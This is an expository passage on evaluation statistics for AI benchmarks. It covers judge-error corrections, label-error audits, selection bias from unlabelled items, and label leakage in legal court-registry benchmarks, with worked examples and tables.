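Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones. If it accepts 69% of all of a model's answers, the model's estimated accuracy is (0.69 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.49 / 0.70 = 70%.

This formula corrects right-or-wrong verdicts and does not directly correct a key of class labels, such as a file in which some court types are wrong. An evaluator could treat "matches the key" as a verdict, but its error rates would then depend on the tested model as well as on the key. In the earlier example with 10 wrong labels, the model that avoids the label errors gives 91 right answers, 81 of which match the key, and all of its wrong answers differ from the key. So q₁ is 0.89 and q₀ is 1. For the model that copies the errors, every right answer matches the key, but only 9 of its 19 wrong answers differ from it, so q₁ is 1 and q₀ is 0.47.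 The formula recovers each model's true accuracy if the evaluator uses that model's own rates. If the evaluator applies the first model's rates to the second, the formula returns an impossible accuracy of 102%.

Researchers estimate the two rates from a sample of answers that humans have also judged. The sample must contain enough right answers to estimate q₁ and enough wrong ones to estimate q₀. Its proportions of right and wrong answers need not match the benchmark's, but the judge must err at the same rates on the sample and the benchmark.

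Prediction-powered inference is a newer method that skips the error rates. Humans judge a random sample of the model's answers, and the evaluator measures by how much the AI judge's acceptance rate differs from theirs. The evaluator then subtracts this difference from the judge's rate on the remaining answers:

estimate = judge's rate on the remaining answers − (judge's rate in the sample − human rate in the sample)

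If the judge accepts 69% of the remaining answers and 70% of the sample, while humans accept 71% of the sample, the estimate is 69% plus the one-point difference, or 70%. The sample has to be random and come from the model under test, because the average difference between human and judge verdicts in the sample must hold for the other answers. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight the less its verdicts agree with the human ones, and uses only the average of the human verdicts if the judge is useless.

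Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that the Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than prediction-powered inference in large samples unless the judge is perfect. They also tested the methods on people's choices between answers from Claude Opus 4 and each of three other models. Each comparison had 414 to 494 choices, and the methods used the human verdicts on a random tenth of them. For three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the 90% intervals from uncorrected judge verdicts never contained the true rate at which people preferred Claude. The Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained it, but they were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, so they ruled out almost nothing. The intervals from PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference, were 27 to 30 points wide. A textbook interval from the 41 to 49 human verdicts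 alone would be about 24 to 26 points wide, so judges as weak as these added little or nothing.

The Rogan–Gladen estimate becomes unreliable when its denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is close to 0. This quantity, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In three of the six combinations J was 0.14, so a 1-point error in the judge's acceptance rate becomes an error of about 7 points in the estimate.

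Reusing one set of error rates for several models saves human work but can make the results worse. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and treated its answer key as the truth. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but both judges assessed Gemma's answers much less accurately (J of 0.09 and 0.18) than Qwen's (0.38 and 0.53).

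| Method | Gemma's lead according to Mistral Large | Gemma's lead according to Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 points | +4.8 points |
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The uncorrected verdicts and the Rogan–Gladen estimates that used the same error rates for both models favored the wrong model, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. With separate error rates, the Rogan–Gladen interval for the first judge ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ favored the right model but greatly overstated its lead. On the mathematics questions, the two models were almost equal, and the judge's error rates did not differ detectably between them. Even so, the Rogan–Gladen method with common rates showed a clear lead for Qwen. Fiedler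 recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with intervals, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models.

Small samples make the corrected estimates imprecise even when the scorer is good. When Crayton applied the Rogan–Gladen formula with 48 rated responses per prompt, a measured difference of 11.3 points became 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to reduce this noise by limiting the judge's error rates to a range that is plausible given the human sample. This adds a little bias but makes the estimates less variable. The mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower than that of the best alternative when they also grouped the answers by the judge's confidence. The method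 helps most when there are few human verdicts, but it cannot correct for a sample that differs from the answers under test. All these methods treat the human verdicts as the truth, which would be a poor assumption for labels like the classroom ratings discussed earlier.

### Finding and fixing the wrong labels

Correcting the answer key itself avoids these assumptions, but rechecking every label can take as much work as labelling the items again. Auditors therefore use models to choose which labels people should check. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues used this approach in 2021 to audit ten widely used test sets, and showed that label errors can change the ranking of models.

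Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (*Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, 2025) examined four datasets labeled for whether a text is consistent with its source. They drew 160 items from each and combined the answers of four language models, including GPT-4, into one prediction. When this prediction differed from the label, two of the researchers judged the item without seeing either answer. They found wrong labels in all four datasets. When the combined models were more than 95% confident in a different answer, the label was wrong in over two-thirds of cases. Individual models performed up to 15% better on the corrected labels.

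The last two columns of the table follow from the published counts.

| Dataset | Models disagree with label | Label wrong | Combined models' accuracy, old labels | Combined models' accuracy, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 65.6% | 86.9% |
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 60.6% | 77.5% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 82.5% | 90.6% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 77.5% | 83.8% |

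The corrections could only raise the combined models' measured accuracy, because Nahum and colleagues rechecked only the items on which the models disagreed with the label, and each item has just two possible answers. When the models and the label were both wrong, the label went uncorrected and the models' answer still counted as correct. The shares of wrong labels in these samples are therefore minimums, and the corrected accuracies are probably somewhat too high. The evidence that the old labels understated the models' accuracy is still strong, because the researchers corrected a label only when they chose the models' answer over it, without knowing which was which.

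In some fields, models' disagreement with a label is much weaker evidence that the label is wrong. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, flagged labels in cybersecurity benchmarks that most of their ten models rejected. An automated checker with web search examined 998 of these labels and confirmed only 23.8% as wrong, while 65.4% were false alarms. Many answers in this field depend on official catalogues of vulnerabilities and attacks that keep changing, so the models may all have lacked the same facts.

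A more refined approach looks at which models disagree. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected answers from 114 models on 20,986 items in seven benchmarks. Three of these are multiple-choice tests of mathematics and science, and four ask which of several answers is best. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests, describes the probability that a model matches the label of an item as

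P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The floor c is the success rate of very weak models, which may guess, and the ceiling d is the success rate of very strong models.

On a normal item, stronger models match the label more often, and d is close to 1. On a mislabelled item, they match it less often, because they give the right answer and the label is wrong. Land and Bikel first estimate each model's ability from items that behave normally. They then fit the curve to each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and compare the fits. If the curve with d = 0 fits better, stronger models match the label less often, and the item goes on a list for review, ranked by how much better that curve fits.

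The method flagged 874 items, about 5% of those it fitted curves to. Of these, 81% had a wrong label or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the items it did not flag. Among the top 200, excluding items whose answer is a matter of taste, 95% of the labels were wrong. Ranking items only by how often the ten strongest models' answers differ from the label gave 91.5%, so most of the benefit comes from using strong models rather than from fitting the curves.

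The figure of 95% relies on GPT-5.4, which read other models' arguments for and against each label and decided whether the label was correct. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking, but it could still make the same errors as the other models. Land and Bikel reviewed the most suspicious items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 detected many real label errors, though it sometimes judged a label correct when neither answer was clearly better.

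Their manual review found three main sources of error:

- **Mechanical labelling rules.** RM-Bench, a test for models that rate answers, often pairs a short answer labelled "better" with a longer one into which its designers had inserted a mistake. In one item the task is to write a program. The "better" answer is a single sentence that restates the task, and the "worse" one contains a working program. The method flagged 32% of the items in the hardest chat section of this benchmark, compared with under 1% of a multiple-choice version of GSM8K.
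- **Errors copied from older benchmarks.** A GSM8K problem asks how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats 4 a day. The key says 150. The correct answer, 240, is not even among the options in the multiple-choice version. Another item, about a falling object, had the correct answer of 209.1 metres in its original source. The key became 198.7 metres when the designers of MMLU-Pro added more options, and a later benchmark copied the wrong key.
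- **Items without a single best answer.** A carriage costs $15 for the first paid hour, and each hour after that is "twice the cost". The total for three paid hours is $75 if every later hour costs $30, and $105 if the price doubles each time.

Strong models can also agree on a wrong answer. The method flagged 6 of 165 items in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Land and Bikel treat these labels as correct because independent experts had confirmed them. On such questions, weak models seem to guess while strong ones agree on a plausible wrong answer, so the pattern of answers looks the same as it would if the label were wrong. People can therefore use the flags to choose which items to check, but they still have to judge for themselves whether each label is wrong.

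The audit also found a real model that resembles the hypothetical one that copies label errors. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B is a reward model, which scores other models' answers so that they can learn from the scores. On the benchmarks that compare answers, it agreed with 78% of the flagged labels, while similar models agreed with 38%. If the flagged labels are wrong, at most 22% of its choices on these items can be right, yet the benchmarks score 78% as correct. The model may have trained on data that overlap with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them, but its answers alone are not enough to tell which.

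Wrong labels become more concentrated when designers keep only the items that current models fail. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using later human relabelling as the truth. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Among the 1,892 images where all 66 image classifiers disagreed with the original label, 61% were mislabelled. A mislabelled image was about twelve times as likely as a correctly labelled one to pass this filter. ImageNet-Hard, a published benchmark built with a similar filter, takes some of its images from ImageNet, and 32% of those have no correct label. Scoring with corrected answers changed the best model's accuracy on the ImageNet images by only about 1 percentage point, but it moved models in the top ten by up to two places.

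## Deciding which items get a label

Benchmark designers leave out many items because they have no usable label for them. If models do better on the remaining items than on the ones left out, the reported accuracy is too high, even when every remaining label is correct.

### Where items drop out

Some sources don't record the information a task's labels need. Ovcharov started with court decisions from 20 jurisdictions and kept six. One requirement was that a jurisdiction's registry have fields for at least two of the benchmark's five tasks. Ovcharov excluded the United States and the United Kingdom because their data lacked structured labels, and Latvia because its registry has no fields for outcome or subject area. Germany's data include a field for subject area, but it is empty, so the benchmark covers no German-language legal system.

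If the data from one of the six countries lacks the field a task needs, Ovcharov leaves the cell for that task and country empty instead of generating labels. Of the 30 cells, 20 have data. This keeps doubtful labels out, but it makes averages across tasks misleading. France has a cell for predicting the outcome of a case, where the best model reaches only 44%, and the Netherlands has none. A model's average would therefore be lower for France than for the Netherlands even if it handled French and Dutch decisions equally well. Ovcharov avoids this by comparing models one cell at a time.

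A field can also exist but be blank in many records. PubChem, a public chemical database, describes about 2 million bioassays, which are experiments that measure a substance's effect on a biological system. Van Weesep, Tedoldi and colleagues found in *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026) that 36% of the records have no entry for the assay's format, such as "cell-based". Over 99.9% have no format term from the standard vocabulary for bioassays. For their main test of language models, they had 1,097 assays with labels from a second database.

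Extraction can fail even when the text contains the answer. *UA-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026), the Ukrainian companion to the European benchmark, has 2,000 decisions from 2024. In one task, a model predicts the outcome of a case from its facts alone, so a parser (a program that splits the text by fixed rules) has to find both the facts and the ruling. Ovcharov used only the 800 decisions for which this worked reliably, but kept 1,794 for the task on cited laws and 1,871 for the one on subject areas.

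A registry's category may have no counterpart among the answers the prompt offers. This happened to 69 French decisions and one Dutch decision in the European task on subject areas. Ovcharov removed them because no answer could have been right, and scored the remaining 928 French and 996 Dutch decisions. Adding an "other" class would have kept the removed decisions in but changed the task slightly.

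Annotators may also disagree about the answer, and many designers then drop the item. *UrduMMLU* (2026), a multiple-choice benchmark in Urdu, began with 17,565 exam questions and kept 14,459. Disagreement accounted for 1,611 of the 3,106 dropped questions. The next largest group had defects such as text garbled in scanning.

Length limits remove items before anyone looks for a label. A decision of 40,000 characters can enter the European benchmark, where the limit is 50,000, but not the Ukrainian one, where it is 30,000.

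### How much selection can change a score

Let C be 1 if the model answers an item correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let L be 1 if the item has a label and 0 if it has none. The accuracy on labelled items is

P(C = 1 and L = 1) / P(L = 1)

The covariance of C and L measures whether correct answers and labels tend to occur together:

Cov(C, L) = P(C = 1 and L = 1) − P(C = 1) × P(L = 1)

Solving this for P(C = 1 and L = 1) and dividing by P(L = 1) gives

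accuracy on labelled items = overall accuracy + Cov(C, L) / P(L = 1)

Suppose 700 of 1,000 items have a label. A model answers 90% of these correctly (630 items) and would answer 60% of the other 300 correctly (180 items). Its overall accuracy is 810 / 1,000 = 81%, but its benchmark score is 90%. The covariance between having a label and being answered correctly is 0.63 − 0.81 × 0.70 = 0.063. Dividing this by the labeled share, 0.70, gives 0.09, which is the 9-point difference.

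The difference between a model's accuracy on the labelled items and its accuracy on all items equals the share of items without labels times the gap in accuracy between labelled and unlabelled items. If 30% of items are unlabelled and the gap is 30 points, the difference is 9 points. Low coverage therefore does not distort the score if models do equally well on both kinds of item. Benchmark designers know the coverage, but they can't measure the gap without the missing labels.

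If nothing is known about the 300 unlabelled items, the model could get anywhere from none to all of them right. Its overall accuracy then lies between 630 / 1,000 = 63% and 930 / 1,000 = 93%. The width of this range always equals the share of items without labels, here 30 percentage points. A benchmark ten times as large, with the same share unlabelled, would have a smaller sampling error but an equally wide range.

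The table applies this calculation to three of the tests above, treating their existing labels as correct.

| Test | Items considered | Items labelled | Accuracy on labelled items | Possible overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1,000 | 700 | 90% | 63–93% |
| French subject areas, best model | 997 | 928 | 67% | 62–69% |
| Ukrainian outcomes, Nemotron Super 3 | 2,000 | 800 | 62% | 25–85% |
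| PubChem assay format, majority vote of models | about 2 million | 1,097 | 96% | 0–100% |

Ovcharov lists the small number of decisions in the Ukrainian task as a limitation because it widens the confidence interval to 3.4 points either way. The missing decisions leave a much wider range of possible scores. The extremes of that range are unlikely, since nothing suggests that a model would get all 1,200 missing decisions wrong. But decisions that follow the standard layout closely enough for a parser may also be easier for a model, and Ovcharov did not test this.

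The French outcome task gives some idea of how large the effect could be. About 93% of its decisions come from the Cour de cassation. Among decisions with the same outcome, models were 13.9 points less accurate on those from the courts of appeal. This gap is based on 59 appeal decisions and narrowly misses statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. If it is real, models would score lower on a sample with a larger share of appeal decisions.

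For PubChem, the range is useless, and any claim about the whole database depends on the assumption that the other assays resemble the 1,097. They may not, because Van Weesep and colleagues discarded assays whose only format label was the general term "assay format", and curators may have used that term for the descriptions they found hardest to classify.

Selection can also affect rankings. If a second model scores 85% on the same 700 items, it gets 35 fewer right than the first, which is a gap of 3.5 points over all 1,000 items. The 300 unlabelled items could shift that gap by up to 30 points in either direction. The second model would overtake the first if it got only 36 more of them right.

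### Keeping only the items that labellers agree on

Many designers give up coverage to get better labels. JudgeBench, which tests models that judge other models' answers, keeps a knowledge question only if a rule-based checker and a language model agree on it. Land and Bikel also list a factuality test that keeps an item only when two language models give it the same label.

*MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) reports the effects of such a filter in unusual detail. The benchmark tests methods for estimating how uncertain a model is about each claim it makes. Dentan and colleagues took about 200 factual questions in each of four languages and had four small models answer each question twice. A program split the 6,448 answers into 34,145 claims. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 then separately labelled every claim as correct or incorrect, using extracts from a relevant Wikipedia page. Dentan and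 colleagues kept an answer only if the two models agreed on every claim in it, and removed seven more answers for technical reasons. This left 4,873 answers (75.6%), which contained 20,751 claims (60.8%).

Two people labelled 100 answers from before the filtering and another 200 from after it. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.797 on the first set and 0.922 on the second. Dentan and colleagues take the increase as confirmation that the filter removed ambiguous answers.

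It could equally have removed hard claims. People also disagree when one of them makes a mistake, which happens more often on hard claims, so removing either ambiguous or hard claims should raise agreement. A benchmark loses nothing by leaving ambiguous claims out of an accuracy score, because they have no single correct label, but leaving out hard claims, which do have one, makes the test easier.

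A similar filter provides good evidence for the first reading. In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) instructed an AI agent to handle the same task at two levels of quality, for example in a friendly and in a cold tone. The label records which transcript should be better. Two small language models then compared the transcripts, and a pair was kept only if both models preferred the transcript labelled as better. Human annotators judged 150 pairs, and their majority agreed with 73.3% of all the labels and with 84.6% of the 104 that passed the filter. By subtraction, it agreed with only 22 of the 46 labels that failed, which is no better than chance. The annotators' confidence hardly differed between the full set and the pairs that passed, so the filter does not seem to have kept only the easy ones.

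Studies of offensive language suggest the opposite. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reanalyses HateXplain, a collection of posts that several annotators had classified as hateful, offensive or normal. A standard classifier matched the majority label on about 80% of the posts on which annotators agreed and on 58% of the disputed ones, for an overall accuracy of 69%. Keeping only the posts on which annotators agreed would have raised the reported accuracy to about 80%. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) also found more model errors on disputed items. Their data were Arabic YouTube comments that three native speakers had checked for sexism. They mention an earlier Algerian dataset that kept only the comments on which all three annotators agreed.

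Even these results don't prove that the disputed items are hard, because a model whose answer matches a minority of annotators loses the point even if that answer is just as defensible. As with the X-rays and the ambiguous replies discussed earlier, whether the items are hard depends on whether better evidence would settle the disagreement. For the factual questions in MUCH, it usually would. Dentan and colleagues report that the disagreements that remained after filtering often arose because the Wikipedia page lacked the necessary information. If the same is true of the claims they removed, many of those claims had a correct label that the annotating models could not find.

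The filter in MUCH also favours short answers. The removed answers contain 8.5 claims on average, and the remaining ones 4.3. (The paper gives 5.3 for the removed answers, but its appendix and the totals show that this is the average of all answers.) The filter would favour short answers even if every claim were equally hard. Suppose the two GPT models disagree on 5% of claims, independently. An answer with four claims then passes the filter with probability 0.95⁴ = 81%, and one with twelve claims with probability 0.95¹² = 54%. The benchmark therefore contains fewer long answers than the answering models gave, and the filter discarded thousands of claims on which both GPT models agreed.

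The four tested models lost different numbers of answers. About 84% of Gemma 3 4B's answers were kept, but only 69% of Llama 3.1 8B's. Among the kept answers, 77% of Gemma's and 49% of Llama's contain at least one false claim. Among all answers, the share with a false claim is between 65% and 81% for Gemma and between 34% and 65% for Llama, depending on how many of the removed answers contained one. Even if every removed Llama answer contained a false claim and no removed Gemma answer did, the two models' shares would only be about equal.

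Agreement filters can't catch errors that both labellers make, and two models from the same company are likely to share mistakes. After filtering, the two human annotators agreed less with the GPT labels (kappa of 0.82 and 0.85) than with each other (0.92), so some of the remaining labels are probably wrong.

High agreement means even less when designers choose the filter to reach it. *From "Help" to Helpful* (2026) evaluates subject lines that language models generated for mental e-health services. The researchers raised the minimum level of agreement between raters step by step until Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa, passed the customary threshold of 0.667. This left 54.2% of the data, with an alpha of 0.70. The filter reduced some rating categories more than others, although the ranking of the models stayed the same. The alpha of 0.70 applies only to the ratings that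 remained, and the raters' reliability on a new batch of subject lines would be lower.

### The same problem in medicine and lending

Medical statisticians worked on this problem decades earlier. To measure how well a screening test detects a disease, researchers need a definitive diagnosis for each patient, often from a biopsy. Doctors mostly order biopsies for patients who test positive, so analyzing only the biopsied patients gives a biased estimate of the test's accuracy. This is called verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published a correction for it in 1983.

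Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with an imaginary cancer screening of 500 people.

| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

The scan was abnormal for 50 of the 55 biopsied people with cancer, an apparent sensitivity of 91%. The correction assumes that people without a biopsy have cancer as often as biopsied people with the same scan result. This gives 100 × 50/75 = 67 cancers among people with abnormal scans and 400 × 5/40 = 50 among those with normal scans. The corrected sensitivity is 67 / 117 = 57%. Specificity rises from 58% to 91%.

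A benchmark can make a method look better than it is if that method, or one similar to it, decides which items people check. Nahum and colleagues, for example, rechecked only the labels that the models disputed. In *CleanPatrick*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for finding near-duplicate photographs of skin diseases. Checking every pair would have taken too long, so they used one image model to propose likely duplicates and had people check only those. Because this could favour methods that resemble the model, they also had people check a sample of pairs proposed by other methods. Methods that compare pixels added no duplicates, and a different image model added 17. Including these changed the leading method's score by no more than 0.1%, so the bias was small.

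Sometimes a missing label cannot be collected later. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem in bail decisions, where researchers can observe whether a defendant returns for the court date only if the judge released that defendant. If a program would have released someone whom the judge detained, there is no outcome to score that decision against. The paper's method, contraction, starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released. The program selects some of them to detain, until its release rate equals that of a stricter judge. If the judges handled similar cases, researchers can then compare how often the defendants released by the program and by the stricter judge failed to return.

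D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, ran into the same problem while advising a company that made small loans. The data showed whether borrowers had repaid, but not whether rejected applicants would have. If an AI system would approve some rejected applicants, amounting to 10% of all applicants, the number of its approvals that would end in default is uncertain by up to 10% of all applicants.

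Statistical adjustment can narrow such a range only with further assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two that together allow an exact estimate. First, among items with the same recorded characteristics, whether an item has a label must be unrelated to what its correct label is. Second, every kind of item must have some chance of getting a label. The first assumption fails if a loan officer relies on an unrecorded impression from an interview. The second fails for the German decisions because none of them has a subject label, and giving more weight to French or Dutch decisions can't make up for that.

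### Checking a sample of the dropped items

Most missing labels in language-model benchmarks are easier to fill in than those in lending. A lawyer can still read a court decision whose subject field is blank. If designers have people label a random sample of the dropped items, they can estimate accuracy on the rest without assuming anything about why the labels were missing.

In the worked example, suppose experts label 50 of the 300 missing items and the model gets 30 of them right. The estimate of its overall accuracy is

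0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.81

Only the second term is uncertain for this set of 1,000 items, with a 95% margin of about

1.96 × 0.3 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 50) = 0.04

Fifty extra labels narrow the possible range from 63–93% to about 77–85%. MUCH's human annotators processed roughly 350 claims an hour, so labeling 100 of the removed answers, which contain about 850 claims, would take one person only about two and a half hours.

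Some medical researchers already work this way. For *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria*, every child who screened positive for rheumatic heart disease had a full heart scan, and so did a random sample of those who screened negative. But six of the 13 studies in a 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, counted only the cancers that screening had found, so they could not measure how many it had missed.

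A small sample is enough to estimate overall accuracy but not measures that depend on rare cases. In the cancer example, the corrected sensitivity is 57% if the 40 biopsies of people with normal scans reveal five cancers, 77% if they reveal two, and 100% if they reveal none. Recall and macro-F1 can be just as unstable when few of the sampled items belong to a rare class. Designers who need these measures have to sample more heavily where they expect to find the rare class, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

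If designers cannot label a sample, they can at least publish the coverage and the reasons for each loss, as *UrduMMLU* does, separately for each group they compare. Readers can then calculate the worst-case range.

The people who label the sample need better evidence than the original labellers had, or they will get stuck on the same items. For MUCH, that would mean consulting more than one Wikipedia page. They also need to be able to record that an item has no single correct answer. The share of items marked this way would show how much the filter had removed ambiguity and how much it had made the test easier.

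## Labels taken from structured metadata

Benchmark designers who take reference labels from structured metadata, such as a registry's court-type field, don't have to pay anyone to read the documents. The drawback is that a document often states the same facts as its record, so a model may find the answer in the text.

### From registry field to label

Each record in Ukraine's state register of court decisions contains the text of a decision and fields for the court, the date, the case number, the type of jurisdiction, the form of judgment and the subject of the case. To build a task for the Ukrainian benchmark, Ovcharov turned the values of one field into a list of options and asked models to choose the right one based on the decision's text. The type of jurisdiction gave four labels: civil, criminal, commercial and administrative. The subject field has 4,106 categories, so Ovcharov first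 used keywords to group them into 22.

One advantage of this method is that it works on large collections. Ovcharov could draw 500 decisions of each type from a register of 99.5 million without anyone having to read through them to find enough commercial ones.

Another advantage is the authority of the institution. For the Swiss benchmark SCALE, an early example, Stern, Vishvaksenan and colleagues (2023) collected 638,000 rulings from federal and cantonal courts. In *One Law, Many Languages*, they called the data "of highest quality" because judges and court clerks had written the texts. Courts and administrative bodies had also curated them, spending about 45 minutes per case removing names by hand. Stern and colleagues estimated that annotating this much material privately would cost billions of dollars.

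These reasons apply to the rulings more than to the labels. Stern and colleagues extracted most of the labels with search patterns. They inferred the area of law from the chamber that heard the case, and a lawyer helped them assign an area to each chamber. This did not always work, because some chambers hear several kinds of case. The label therefore depends on the researchers' judgment as well as the court's choice of chamber. Another SCALE label comes more directly from the court. It marks a ruling as "critical" if the Federal Supreme Court published it as a leading decision, and a ruling becomes a leading decision by being published as one.

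The third advantage is independence from the tested models. A language model that produces labels might make the same mistakes as the tested models, whereas a court clerk does not. However, a tested model's training data may include the decision and its record. Ovcharov checked the European benchmark for signs of this by comparing accuracy on decisions dated up to 2023 with accuracy on decisions from 2025 onwards, within the same task and label. All nine models were less accurate on the recent decisions, by 0.3 to 3.0 points. According to their published cutoff dates, the training data of Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick end in December 2023 and August 2024, so these two models cannot have memorised the recent decisions. Their accuracy fell by 2.4 and 2.1 points, no more than that of several other models, so the comparison shows no sign of memorisation but does not rule it out.

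### When the text contains the answer

Label leakage occurs when the text shown to the model contains the reference label or a direct sign of it. Metadata labels are especially prone to leakage because they describe the document. For example, a Polish judgment has the heading *WYROK* ("judgment"), and the Dutch registry publishes certain legal opinions with the line *Conclusie* ("opinion"). Both words are also labels in Ovcharov's benchmark.

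*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues, 2025) reports leakage in two widely used legal datasets, in which a model reads a description of a case and predicts which legal provisions are relevant. One dataset covers Indian criminal cases, and the other covers cases before the European Court of Human Rights. In one Indian case, the text mentions that the police registered an offence under Sections 498A, 506B and 324 of the penal code. The correct labels are Sections 406, 498A and 324, so a program that copied the numbers from the text would get two of the three labels right. Pawar and colleagues argue that the description of a case that has not yet reached a court would contain only facts.

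To fix this, they replaced every number in the texts with a fixed character. This also removes dates and sums of money, but it is safer than trying to recognise section numbers, which courts write in many different ways. They found the problem in randomly chosen cases and give no figure for how common it is or how much it raises scores.

The Ukrainian benchmark suggests that the effect can be large. When Ovcharov added three worked examples to the prompt, six of the seven largest models improved by 9 to 18 points at identifying the form of a judgment. A smaller model, Nemotron Nano 12B, rose from 51.8% to 90.4%. Ovcharov attributed the gains to the documents' distinctive headers. If so, the models may have learned from the examples to look at the headers, without learning anything about Ukrainian procedure.

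### A scan that uses no model

The current revision of *Multi-Legal-Bench* measures leakage directly. It covers registries in France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania. Ovcharov tested nine models on twelve cells, each a single task in one country, and left out a Czech cell that contains only one class.

The first instrument is a keyword scan that uses no training and no legal knowledge. A short program reads the first 1,500 characters of the text that the models see and looks for the names of the labels offered in the prompt. If it finds several, it returns the longest. If it finds none, it returns the most frequent label in the cell.

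Three French decisions that serve as worked examples in the prompt show how this works. The options are *cassation*, *appel* and *tribunal*.

- The 2021 decision of the Cour de cassation has the court's name at the top. The scan returns *cassation*, which is correct.
- A judgment from Nice begins with the name of the regional court of appeal, followed by "Tribunal judiciaire de Nice". The scan finds both *appel* and *tribunal* and returns the longer word, which is correct.
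- A decision of the court of appeal in Montpellier also names the tribunal in Béziers whose judgment is under appeal. The scan again returns *tribunal*, but the correct label is *appel*.

Even this crude rule identifies the type of French court correctly in 84% of cases, against a majority baseline of 33%. It reaches 96% on the form of Dutch documents, where the baseline is 50%. It reaches 66% on the form of Polish judgments, where the nine models score only 67% to 74%.

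The label names explain the Polish figure. The three equally common labels are *postanowienie* (order), *wyrok* (judgment) and *wyrok_uzasadnienie* (judgment with reasons). The last one, with its underscore, does not occur in ordinary text, so the scan returns *wyrok* for both kinds of judgment. It can get at most two of the three classes right, so its accuracy cannot exceed 67%.

In three more cells the scan beats the baseline by a smaller margin, and in the other six it does no better. One of the six is the type of procedure in Dutch cases, which most models still identify with over 90% accuracy. Ovcharov concludes that a cell can be easy without containing the names of its labels. However, the options in this cell are English words such as "appeal" and "provisional", while the decisions are in Dutch. A scan for the English words would find nothing even if every decision named its procedure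 in Dutch, so a low scan score is weak evidence that a cell is free of leakage.

### Masking the label names

A successful scan shows that the answer is in the text but not that the models rely on it. To test this, Ovcharov removed the label names and asked the models again, in the six cells where the scan had beaten the baseline. The procedure has four steps:

1. Cut the decision to the length that the model normally sees, so that both versions cover the same passage.
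2. Replace every label name with a neutral placeholder, including its other grammatical forms, such as *wyroku* and *wyrokiem* for *wyrok*. This removes 6 to 10 occurrences per document on average.
3. Repeat the scan to check that the names are gone.
4. Put the same question to the same model and compare its two answers for each document.

Case identifiers can also reveal the label. In the Dutch cell, Ovcharov also masked the identifier's code for the issuing body. French identifiers would cause a similar problem if they appeared in the text. According to the European e-Justice Portal, identifiers of Cour de cassation decisions include a two-letter code, such as AV for an opinion or OR for an order of the court's first president. Opinions and orders are both labels in the French task on the form of decisions.

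Ovcharov used McNemar's test to decide whether a model had become less accurate with masking. The test uses only the documents that the model answered correctly in one condition, masked or unmasked, but not the other. If masking made no difference, these documents should be split about evenly between the two conditions. Nine models in six cells required 54 tests, some of which would look significant by chance, so Ovcharov applied Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many tests. Accuracy still fell significantly in 39 of the 54.

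| Cell | Majority baseline | Scan, names visible | Scan, names masked | Nine models, names visible | Nine models, names masked | Models with a significant drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch document form | 50% | 96% | 51% | 99–100% | 52–100% | 6 |
| French court type | 33% | 84% | 33% | 99–100% | 92–100% | 4 |
| Polish judgment form | 33% | 66% | 33% | 67–74% | 57–71% | 6 |
| French decision form | 21% | 45% | 17% | 54–78% | 31–75% | 7 |
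| Lithuanian case type | 25% | 49% | 25% | 73–99% | 50–96% | 8 |
| Czech judgment form | 50% | 56% | 46% | 58–96% | 45–91% | 8 |

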